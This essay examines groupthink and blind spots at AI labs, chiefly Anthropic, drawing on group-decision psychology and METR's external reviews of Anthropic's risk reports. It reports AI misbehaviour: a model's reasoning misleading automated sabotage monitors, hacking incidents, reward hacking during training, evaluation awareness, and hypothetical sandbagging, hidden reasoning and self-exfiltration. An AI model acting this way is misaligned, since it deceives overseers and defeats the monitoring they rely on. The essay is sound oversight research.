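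The incidents also include an example of correlated error, in which several judges make the same mistake. Anthropic tested whether new automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's human analysts had accepted the same reasoning in July. Adding a second judge helps much less when both rely on the same misleading text.

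Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no solution within its permitted limits and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. A tester who didn't assume that exercises work as designed might have tried a broken one. But an exercise can break in countless ways, and the important one is much easier to pick out afterwards.

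### Scores for written commitments

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve published safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, the AI developer Cohere had the lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

The assessment treats risk culture as part of governance, along with decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, and transparency. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that adopted the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, the largest such gap in any part of the assessment. Most developers could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero.

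Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring was partly subjective and that they graded whether commitments were present, not how good they were. Written commitments are a particularly rough guide to culture. A lab might welcome dissent without writing a policy about it, or promise to protect dissenters and then sideline them. Even a perfect score wouldn't rule out a blind spot, since NASA's managers had one despite following their procedures.

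Several developers measure risk relative to their competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards weaken across the industry. If every lab uses the others as its baseline, they may not notice a gradual decline. But the companies describe this comparison in their published frameworks, so they may understand the risk and accept it.

### Do the disaster papers offer more than an analogy?

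Barkett and colleagues compare AI development with the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019. They look for four conditions in each case: pressure to deliver, a belief that past success proves safety, an organisation that keeps information from decision-makers, and outside oversight that has lost its independence. They argue that AI labs now have all four.

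The comparison with Boeing is strongest on oversight. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX that the US Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee. AI companies likewise do most of the evaluation of their own models. The paper's evidence about what happens inside the labs is weaker. It relies on public departures, tests that missed worrying behaviour, and OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident, all of which have other possible explanations.

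To show that AI labs are gradually accepting warning signs as normal, a researcher would need something like Vaughan's flight-by-flight history of the shuttle. It would have to record what warnings a lab saw, how staff judged each one, and whether they later changed what they would accept.

Anthropic's disclosures contain parts of such a history, and the evidence in them is mixed. The company had already reported milder forms of the behaviour behind the 2026 incidents, and it says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences could be. Its reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. Both cases resemble the way NASA's engineers grew used to damaged O-rings.

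But unlike NASA, which waived its launch constraint and kept flying, Anthropic sometimes stopped when it saw a problem. In February, staff discarded three days of training after they saw signs that a model was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its assigned tasks. In April, they froze changes to the training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use as faulty. They reinstated those only after fixing them.

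Kroll and colleagues argue that before past disasters, people usually knew about the hazards but failed to act for organisational, political and economic reasons. This counts against the blind-spot explanation. They say business pressure led Boeing to suppress many of the safety activities around a new flight-control system on the 737 MAX. If the same is true of AI labs, pointing out a danger won't be enough, because someone also has to make the company act.

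One clear blind spot among AI developers occurred outside the frontier labs, in a model for allocating medical care. Its developers used past spending as a measure of how ill patients were. Less money is spent on Black patients in the United States than on others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The developers had worried about bias in general, but they didn't see that their choice of measure was hiding it in their own model.

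### What staff and reporters describe

Reporting supports the idea that Anthropic selected people for shared beliefs, at least in its early years. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most early employees came from the AI safety community. Many belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and came to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers.

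Some of the selection may have happened during recruitment. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls a recruiter asking him to consider pledging two-thirds of his equity to charity and mentioning that all the co-founders had done so. A newcomer can learn from such a request what colleagues value, and it may put off people who don't share those values. It could also improve judgement about risk, because someone who plans to give away most of their shares has less to gain from an optimistic assessment. Vendrov held a junior role between 2022 and 2023, and warns that his recollections favour emotionally intense moments and don't describe the company as a whole.

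Amodei also seems to strongly influence what staff believe. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article on how he leads through essays, long internal memos and twice-monthly talks to the whole company. The Post found that these had established "a constellation of beliefs". A leader whose views everyone knows in advance is one of Janis's warning signs. But shared beliefs can be correct, and this reporting gives no example of a particular risk that staff missed.

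In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Thompson (2026) argues that Anthropic feels free to favour its business aggressively because it believes in its own commitment to safety. This is plausible, but a company that only wanted to beat its competitors would often behave the same way.

Calvin's list of complaints has a similar problem. It includes $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Anthropic's decision to drop its earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was under control. Amodei replied that the company has more influence over the rest of the industry when it is at the frontier, and that the policy needed flexibility. He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as strong safeguards against biological weapons. They mostly disagree about choices Anthropic made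 deliberately, so outsiders who share Calvin's view would be objecting to a risk the company had accepted rather than pointing out one it had missed.

Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and former staff also told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown, which is close to the opposite of excessive unity. If the shared mission is weakening, commercial pressure should explain more of the company's decisions and groupthink less. Senior staff could still be closely united even if the wider workforce isn't, but Nolan's account doesn't show whether they are.

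### Why people resign

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the early stages of training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Newton (2026) reported in *The AI safety vibe shift* that his resignation post had 159 million views within days. Coxon warned that Anthropic was reckless to keep developing advanced AI. In November, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

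Coxon's resignation is evidence of a serious disagreement, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had overlooked the danger. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus for investors. Coxon and the company's leaders both thought AI could cause a catastrophe, but they disagreed about whether to keep building it.

His departure fits the idea that an organisation grows more uniform when doubters leave, but one resignation can't establish such a pattern. A researcher would have to find out whether employees with strong doubts leave more often than their colleagues, and whether they are replaced by people with fewer doubts.

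The company's response is somewhat more suggestive. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), a critical post on the forum LessWrong, recounts a television interview in which Amodei insisted that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost immediately. If Amodei meant what he said, he had misunderstood a prominent critic on a basic point. But he may have been trying to protect the company's reputation, and it's impossible to tell which from the exchange alone.

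### Disagreement inside the labs

Many AI researchers are voicing their doubts, which is evidence against groupthink, because groupthink keeps doubters quiet. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Anthropic says some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter calling for greater coordination on pacing.

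Disagreement continued after the letter. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates and reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer thought the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some wanted to stop training new ones, while others thought the problems could be fixed.

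Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety. The first complaint could describe a blind spot among executives, perhaps because warnings are weakened before they reach them. The second describes a risk that executives understand and accept for money. The companies dispute this. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company.

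Public statements by senior staff make it unlikely that the labs are simply unaware of the risks. In September, the head of alignment at Anthropic wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promoted his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development.

All this is good evidence against the strongest version of the groupthink claim, that nobody inside dares to question the company's direction, but it doesn't show that staff question every important assumption. Someone can sign a letter calling for coordinated pacing and still believe that their own company would make things worse by stopping alone. That belief also makes it easier to stay in the job. The number of signatures is weak evidence of what everyone else thinks. Even if all the signatories had worked at Anthropic, they would have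 been only about a fifth of its workforce as of November.

Anthropic has also raised its own rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, from "very low" to "low". It wasn't making these judgements entirely in private, because METR (2026) had already reviewed an unredacted version of its February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. A group determined to explain away bad news would be unlikely to publish a worse rating. But the change would suggest that Anthropic had found a blind spot of its own only if staff raised the rating because they had found a flaw in their earlier reasoning. They could instead have applied the same reasoning to newer, more capable models and reached a higher rating.

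## What can an outside challenger add?

AI labs, their critics and would-be auditors all expect outsiders to help, but in different ways. Some want people who don't share the company's assumptions. Others want specialist knowledge, written reasons for decisions, backing for employees who already have doubts, or assurance the public can trust. Only some of these would do much to address a blind spot.

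### What people expect outsiders to do

Brundage and colleagues argue in detail for outside audits of AI companies. They expect auditors to be more sceptical than employees and so help protect against groupthink. They also expect auditors who work with several companies to pass on good methods and spot problems that no single company would notice. That second benefit isn't guaranteed, since one of Irregular's faulty tests went unnoticed at several of its customers.

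The labs give similar reasons. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators can "identify blind spots", report incidents, and check that the company keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help confirm its safety claims and guard against blind spots.

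Outsiders may also know things that a lab's staff don't. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, suggested that such a board could compare the hazards a company has identified with a standard list and point out what is missing. They thought that companies might be particularly likely to miss diffuse risks, and that many are remote from the people their systems affect most.

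An outside specialist can still share the lab's assumptions. A virologist who believes the lab must stay ahead of its rivals might find a serious mistake in its pathogen tests but never question the decision to build the model. A critic of the whole industry might question that decision but be unable to interpret the test results, so a lab that wants both kinds of challenge will probably need more than one person.

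An outsider can change a lab's behaviour before finding anything wrong. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies expecting an independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. Staff also have to write down, for a reviewer, steps in their reasoning that colleagues would accept without question.

Experiments give this idea some support. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience thinks, they tend to move towards its view. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for ways to defend their choice. A lab that uses the same reviewer for every report may lose some of the benefit, because its staff learn which arguments that reviewer accepts.

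Some employees may already see the problem but need help getting others to listen. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or approve a model early so that it can launch on time. Schuett and colleagues imagine an engineer who finds a severe flaw but whose research lead threatens to fire them if they speak up. They suggest that an ethics board could be a trusted contact for such employees and take their case to the directors, but warn that handling this badly could make things worse.

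In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants gave the wrong answer about 37% of the time, but only about a quarter as often when one actor gave the right answer. They also conformed less when one actor gave a different wrong answer. Judging the risk of a catastrophe is much harder than comparing lines, but the experiment suggests that an outsider can help without knowing more than the staff do. On the night before Challenger's launch, someone who insisted on hearing directly from Thiokol's engineers might have been more useful than another expert on rubber seals.

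The main reason Anthropic gives for using outside evaluators is public assurance. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety decisions, because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine this material and publish their evidence and conclusions. Brundage and colleagues think audits would also help customers, investors and insurers, who need to know how risky a system is but mostly can't test it themselves.

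This kind of assurance would be valuable even if a lab had no blind spots, but it can require a different audit from one meant to find them. A customer may want a standard verdict for comparing companies, while finding an overlooked danger requires the freedom to investigate unexpected results. An auditor could verify every claim in a risk report and still miss a danger the report doesn't mention.

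Outside review can also weaken a lab's own risk assessment. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board to catch mistakes. Some advocates of audits also have an interest in their adoption. Staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. They know evaluation well, but their organisations would probably get more work if companies adopted the paper's proposal.

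### How much an independent judgement is worth

Asking more insiders may improve a lab's judgement very little. Suppose ten employees each estimate, with some error, how likely a model is to cause a particular harm. Assume each employee's error has a variance (average squared size) of 1. The correlation between two employees' errors, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match.

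To find the variance of the average of N estimates, add the N individual variances, each equal to 1, and the N(N − 1) covariances between different employees, each equal to r. Then divide the total by N². The result simplifies to:

r + (1 − r)/N

The second term shrinks as the group grows, but the first doesn't, because averaging can't remove correlated error. If r is 0.6 (an invented figure), the average of ten insiders' estimates has a variance of 0.64, and the average of a hundred has a variance of 0.604. If their errors were unrelated, the variance for ten people would be 0.1.

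Adding one outsider who is as accurate as an employee but makes unrelated errors lowers the variance of the group's estimate from 0.64. The best method weights the insiders' average and the outsider's estimate in inverse proportion to their variances, which gives a combined variance of 1/(1/0.64 + 1/1), or about 0.39. If the outsider instead has one equal vote in eleven, the variance is (10² × 0.64 + 1)/11², or about 0.54. An outsider who shares much of the insiders' error (a covariance of 0.5 with each of them) helps much less.

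| Who judges | How they combine their estimates | Variance of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten insiders | Equal votes | 0.64 |
| A hundred insiders | Equal votes | 0.604 |
| Ten insiders and one independent outsider | Best weights | 0.39 |
| Ten insiders and one independent outsider | Equal votes | 0.54 |
| Ten insiders and one outsider who shares much of their error | Best weights | 0.61 |

One independent outsider therefore helps far more than ninety extra insiders, but most of the gain depends on how much weight the lab gives the outsider's estimate and how independent that estimate is. To reach 0.39, the lab has to give the outsider 39% of the total weight, more than six times any one employee's share, which a company is unlikely to do for a visitor. With a covariance of 0.5, almost nine tenths of the benefit disappears, so it matters whether evaluators have social and financial ties to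 the lab.

The calculation depends most on the assumption that the outsider is as accurate as an insider. Someone who has spent three weeks with a model may well be less accurate than the people who built it. Suppose the outsider's typical error is twice as large, for a variance of 4. If the lab adjusts the weights for this, adding the outsider still lowers the variance of the combined estimate to 0.55. But if the lab wrongly treats the outsider as equally accurate and gives the outsider's estimate 39% of the weight, the variance rises to 0.85, which is worse than having no outsider.

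The calculation also assumes that nobody consistently overestimates or underestimates, that the lab knows the correlations when it chooses the weights, and that people are estimating a number. Nobody appears to have measured r at an AI lab. Measuring it for catastrophic risks would be difficult because there are few outcomes to compare with the estimates.

Averaging also leaves out what may be an outsider's most useful contribution, an explanation of what the insiders have got wrong. With r at 0.6, each employee's error has a shared part, with a variance of 0.6, and a personal part, with a variance of 0.4. If the outsider identifies the mistaken assumption behind the shared part and all ten employees correct it, only their personal errors remain, and their average has a variance of 0.04 even without the outsider's own estimate. Explaining the mistake could therefore help much more than adding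 another estimate to the average, provided that the insiders listen.

### Do groups use what only one member knows?

Psychologists study this with puzzles called hidden profiles, in which the facts known to everyone favour a poor choice and only facts held by individual group members reveal the best one.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked students in groups of four to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two had four of each. In some groups, every student read everything. In the others, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and each saw a different two. The experimenters warned all the students that others in their group might have information they didn't.

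When every member of a group had all the facts, 83% of groups chose candidate A. Only 18% did when the same facts were spread across the members. Discussion often made things worse. In one version of the experiment, the share of students who preferred candidate B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterwards.

The results give little reason to expect one outsider to change a group's mind. In the experiment, 25 groups started with three members backing one candidate and one backing another, and the lone member's candidate never won. Only seven of the groups with scattered information chose A, and all seven began with at least two members who preferred A. Seven groups is a small sample, but together with Asch's result, it suggests that an outsider may have more influence if at least one employee already has the same doubt.

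Larger groups don't seem to do better. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, an experiment on group decisions, cites earlier work in which bigger groups talked longer and spent a larger share of the time on facts everyone already knew.

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009) found the same pattern in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, which combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. Groups performed better when members shared more of what only they knew, with a correlation of 0.50. The benefit looks smaller on objective measures such as profits or simulation scores, where the correlation between performance and information sharing of any kind was 0.21.

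Teams focused more on what everyone already knew when a question had no clearly right answer, as is probably the case for most of the hard judgements in a risk report. Teams of similar people also shared more information than mixed teams did, though the correlation was only 0.22. So outsiders, who have the most to tell a group of insiders, may find it somewhat harder to exchange information with them.

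One newcomer needn't stop colleagues from talking openly. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to work out who had committed a crime. When each member had clues the others lacked, groups of acquaintances and groups of two acquaintances and a stranger both did better than groups of strangers. When everyone had all the clues, the groups of strangers did best. A group with one stranger seems able to use scattered information about as well as a group of acquaintances, though the experiment doesn't show that the stranger improved the decision.

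Even a full exchange of information may not lead to the right decision. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt first gave each participant individual information about job candidates, then a record of a discussion that included all the facts. Participants whose first information had pointed to the wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one, because they tended to judge new facts by whether they fitted the preference they had already formed. An executive who decides after reading the staff's risk report, and only then receives an outsider's review, may judge that review in much the same way.

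Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups shared more information when their discussions were structured and their members cooperated. In a 1995 experiment, Stasser, Dennis Stewart and Gwen Wittenbaum found that groups brought up more of the facts scattered among their members when everyone knew in advance who was the expert on what. An outsider the lab has appointed for a recognised specialty may therefore get a better hearing than a member of a student group who happens to have the crucial fact.

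### Does the critic have to mean it?

A lab could try to get the benefit of disagreement more easily by telling one of its own employees to argue the other side, which researchers call devil's advocacy. Anthropic's internal criticism of its draft risk reports is similar.

In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk pooled experiments that typically compared people who received only an expert's recommendation with people who also received a critique of its assumptions. He found that the critique tended to improve decisions. A more elaborate method, in which someone develops a rival plan from opposite assumptions, had no clear advantage over relying on the expert alone.

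Devil's advocacy can also help when information is scattered across a group. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that simply talked, but they also had more personal conflict, which might make a good decision harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that the technique may help less when the group's information is more misleading.

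In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups in which one member seemed to disagree sincerely with groups in which the experimenters had openly asked a member to play devil's advocate. Participants who had faced the sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions afterwards. The assigned critic was less effective even when the group knew that this person believed the argument. One explanation is that people feel they have dealt with an objection once they have heard an assigned critic raise it. But the researchers measured the ideas people produced, so the study does not show that sincere dissent makes a group's final judgement more accurate.

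A 2006 experiment by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues comes closer to that. They gave 135 groups of three people a hidden profile about four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite rarely found the best candidate. Groups that began by disagreeing did better, even when nobody initially favoured the best candidate, and better still when somebody did.

That result conflicts with the earlier student election. Stasser and Titus had expected groups divided between two inferior candidates to discuss A more thoroughly, but only 12% of them chose A, compared with 24% of the groups that leaned towards one inferior candidate. The difference was not statistically significant, and there were only 38 groups in total. The 2006 experiment was larger, so it deserves more weight. It suggests that an outsider could sometimes help by disagreeing sincerely, even if their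 conclusion is wrong.

Insiders can also disagree sincerely. An employee who thinks the next model is too dangerous may be a better challenger than an external reviewer who already agrees with the lab, especially since the employee knows more about the model. The outsider's advantage is mainly that the lab can't as easily punish them or quietly overrule them. A lab that chooses reviewers whose views it finds comfortable may hear little disagreement from them.

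### From students to expert committees

*Quality of group decisions by board members* notes that most research on hidden profiles has used undergraduates. They usually meet as strangers, talk briefly about an invented problem, and have little reason to care about the answer. An expert committee differs in all of these ways, but the differences don't always help it.

Weak motivation doesn't seem to explain the failures. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid participants according to their choices and made sure everyone in a group wanted the same thing. The groups still chose the worse option most of the time.

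Professional training doesn't remove the problem either. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998), in *Diagnosing groups*, gave teams of three physicians two invented medical cases. Some of the information went to all three members, and the rest was divided among them. The physicians were more likely to bring up the information they shared, and brought it up earlier. Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000), in *Decision Making of Clinical Teams*, studied 24 teams made up of a resident, an intern and a medical student. Each member watched a different version of a video interview with an actor playing a patient. According to a later review, *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, the teams again talked more about what they all knew, and were less likely to make the right diagnosis when members had only part of the information. The participants' experience made no significant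 difference to their accuracy.

Given these studies, the basic tendency probably carries over to experts who review AI risks, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Even the medical teams were brought together for an experiment, whereas a reviewer may have weeks to read a risk report, ask for missing data and write a response that nobody can interrupt. This should make it easier for a lone outsider to be heard. But students can't lose a job or delay a product by changing their minds, so the experiments leave out some of the pressures that might make a lab resist.

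Researchers also design hidden profiles so that the obvious answer is wrong. The eightfold difference Li Lu and colleagues found between groups with scattered facts and groups with shared facts applies only to puzzles of this kind, and nobody knows how often the evidence inside an AI lab is arranged this way. If the facts everyone has point to the right answer, a group can discuss only those facts and still get it right.

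The lack of feedback about catastrophes also makes it hard for a lab to learn whose judgement to trust. If a lab rejects an outsider's sound warning of a 1% risk, nothing will go wrong 99 times out of 100. The lab will then have little evidence about whether that outsider deserved more than one vote in eleven.

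## What have outside reviewers found in labs' risk assessments?

METR reviewed Anthropic's arguments about catastrophic risk five times between October 2025 and November 2026. Each time it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk but found fault with the reasoning. A separate team reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case in April 2026, with much less access. Detailed public reviews of a lab's whole argument are still rare, so most of the evidence comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic.

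### Anthropic's first two sabotage reports

Anthropic wrote its first report on sabotage by its models as practice for rules it might later impose on itself. The report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model weakening safety research, hiding flaws in code, or copying itself out of the company's control. Its conclusion rested on three general claims about Claude Opus 4: that it made too many mistakes on long tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones, and was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals.

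According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the full text of the risk report, a draft of its internal review, and sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour. METR also interviewed key Anthropic employees. Early on, it sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it expected the report's argument to depend on, and asked the company to confirm them. It followed up on some of the answers, asking for instance how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors.

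METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly over the second claim. Anthropic had inferred that a model with deceptive motives would probably have revealed them in its written reasoning. METR replied that a model might never need to write out a simple bad goal, much as a person can tell a small lie without planning it in words. It thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of this "instinctual" reasoning without Anthropic's tests making it obvious. But it considered this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and METR's experience with earlier models.

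Some of the smaller objections also concerned unsupported assumptions. Anthropic had treated how easily people could trick Opus 4 as a sign that the model couldn't carry out complex plans. METR thought this was barely evidence, since a capable model can be gullible. Anthropic had also argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be less capable, because staff would then give it fewer opportunities to do harm. METR pointed out that a model might do so to mislead researchers about the trend in capabilities while it waited for a better opportunity.

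METR agreed that the risk was low, and its comments changed Anthropic's report before publication. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 and 9. METR says Anthropic addressed many of its objections, though the drop doesn't show exactly how many, because some of the final issues were new. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also told readers more about how its models differed from one another.

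The next review, in March 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again argued that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR saw an unredacted version of the report and other internal material. It also drew on its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete and on early results from tests it hadn't released.

This time METR's main concern was Anthropic's alignment assessment, the tests meant to show whether the model behaves as its developers intend. A model that recognises it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave better than it otherwise would. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment hadn't caught, and suspected there was more. It thought several supporting claims were weak without further experiments. It still agreed with the conclusion, but said its confidence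 was partly due to the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic sent METR a revised version of the report on March 3. METR reviewed both versions and advised readers to rely on its review of the first, because it shows what METR thought of the original report.

METR was right to suspect undiscovered misbehaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 was responsible for the January hacking incident that staff discovered only in August. METR and Anthropic therefore both assessed the model in March without knowing about the incident. It happened in testing and caused nothing like a catastrophe, so it doesn't overturn METR's verdict, but it shows why a lack of known incidents is limited reassurance.

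### The staff survey

METR's May 2026 review is the clearest example of a reviewer accepting a conclusion but rejecting the argument for it. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. A model that could automate research might advance dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI, faster than people could respond. Much of Anthropic's argument relied on a small survey of its own staff about how they used Opus 4.6.

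METR had access to some non-public material, including information left over from an earlier review. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR also knew from its own research that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had slowed them down by 19%.

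That error would make a model look more useful than it was. If Anthropic's staff had the same bias, a survey in which they reported little automation would be more reassuring. But people using a much stronger model a year later may not make the same mistake.

Suppose Anthropic asks ten randomly chosen researchers whether the model could do their job, and all ten say no. If 26% of all its researchers would have said yes, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting ten noes. So a sample this small can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that about a quarter of researchers think the model could replace them.

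METR found that Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no when it summarised the results. In the invented survey, this would mean reporting nine noes and a blank as ten noes. If the missing answer would have been yes, the survey could no longer rule out a share of about 39%. That answer might also be the most important one, since a researcher who has watched the model do a whole job knows something the other nine may not.

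The miscount looks like a clerical error that any careful colleague could have caught. METR's other main objection comes closer to identifying a blind spot. Anthropic had concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research, and METR said Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before that. If AI doubles researchers' speed, a dangerous capability could arrive much sooner even though people are still in charge. An outsider could see this gap using only the evidence available at the time. But Anthropic may not have simply overlooked it, since someone there could have raised it and lost the argument.

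METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 if it had only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of what it had learned since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so.

METR might therefore have reached a different verdict if it had done the same review before the release. It could have run its own tests by then, but it wouldn't have had the public's reports. Relying on experience after release is also a little like NASA's use of each safe shuttle flight to justify the next. The inference is stronger here because users would probably notice if a model could do whole research jobs, but it would be much weaker for a rare disaster that gives no warning.

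METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and more detailed answer options, and other evidence that might show a change earlier. It also wrote a second review to cover the revisions it expected Anthropic to publish. In that updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still said that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

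### Misalignment and the speed of research

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, was 186 pages long, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Two of METR's reviews followed that autumn, each covering a different section of the report.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret, and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had detected. It acknowledged that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed, which had been one of METR's main worries in March. Anthropic may have been responding to METR, but its own researchers were also studying the problem. The company also included a review of the assessment by Claude, an odd choice of reviewer because the assessment concerns whether Claude itself can be trusted.

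*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers described their work as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

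Anthropic could have blocked the review but removed nothing from it, and METR says that none of its conclusions changed in response to the company's comments. The most definite change was in access, where METR expected different terms for future work because Anthropic had already announced a plan to let outside evaluators see much more.

A year earlier, METR had found the evidence in Anthropic's pilot report rigorous enough to support the main conclusion. Anthropic's reports haven't necessarily got worse since then. A report can have many gaps and still support its conclusion if the model can't do much harm, but that is harder to argue with each more capable model.

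The November review returned to automated research, this time with far better access. Anthropic had written in its August report that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The factor of 2 mattered because of a threshold in Anthropic's own policy, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model crosses the threshold when Anthropic observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly responsible for the increase, rather than, say, faster growth in computing power.

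Anthropic had been less definite in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, reports that the internal version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that saying "roughly two" would have been more informative.

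In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording was technically consistent with its best estimate, but it gave readers the impression that the models had not crossed the threshold, when nobody could tell whether they had.

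Anthropic's staff had written down the uncertainty themselves but left it out of what they told the public, so this doesn't look like a blind spot. An evaluator with the private version could find the problem by comparing it with the public one, but a reader with only the public version couldn't, however sceptical they were.

METR also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR's evaluators benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal data on training, and interviews with researchers. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, they wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

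The estimate drew partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. In METR's main analysis, the index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It estimated that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase, but described that figure as subjective. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on how much AI had contributed.

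METR also saw informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. It treated these as very loose evidence. Even if the staff were right, research overall may speed up by less, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for it to run.

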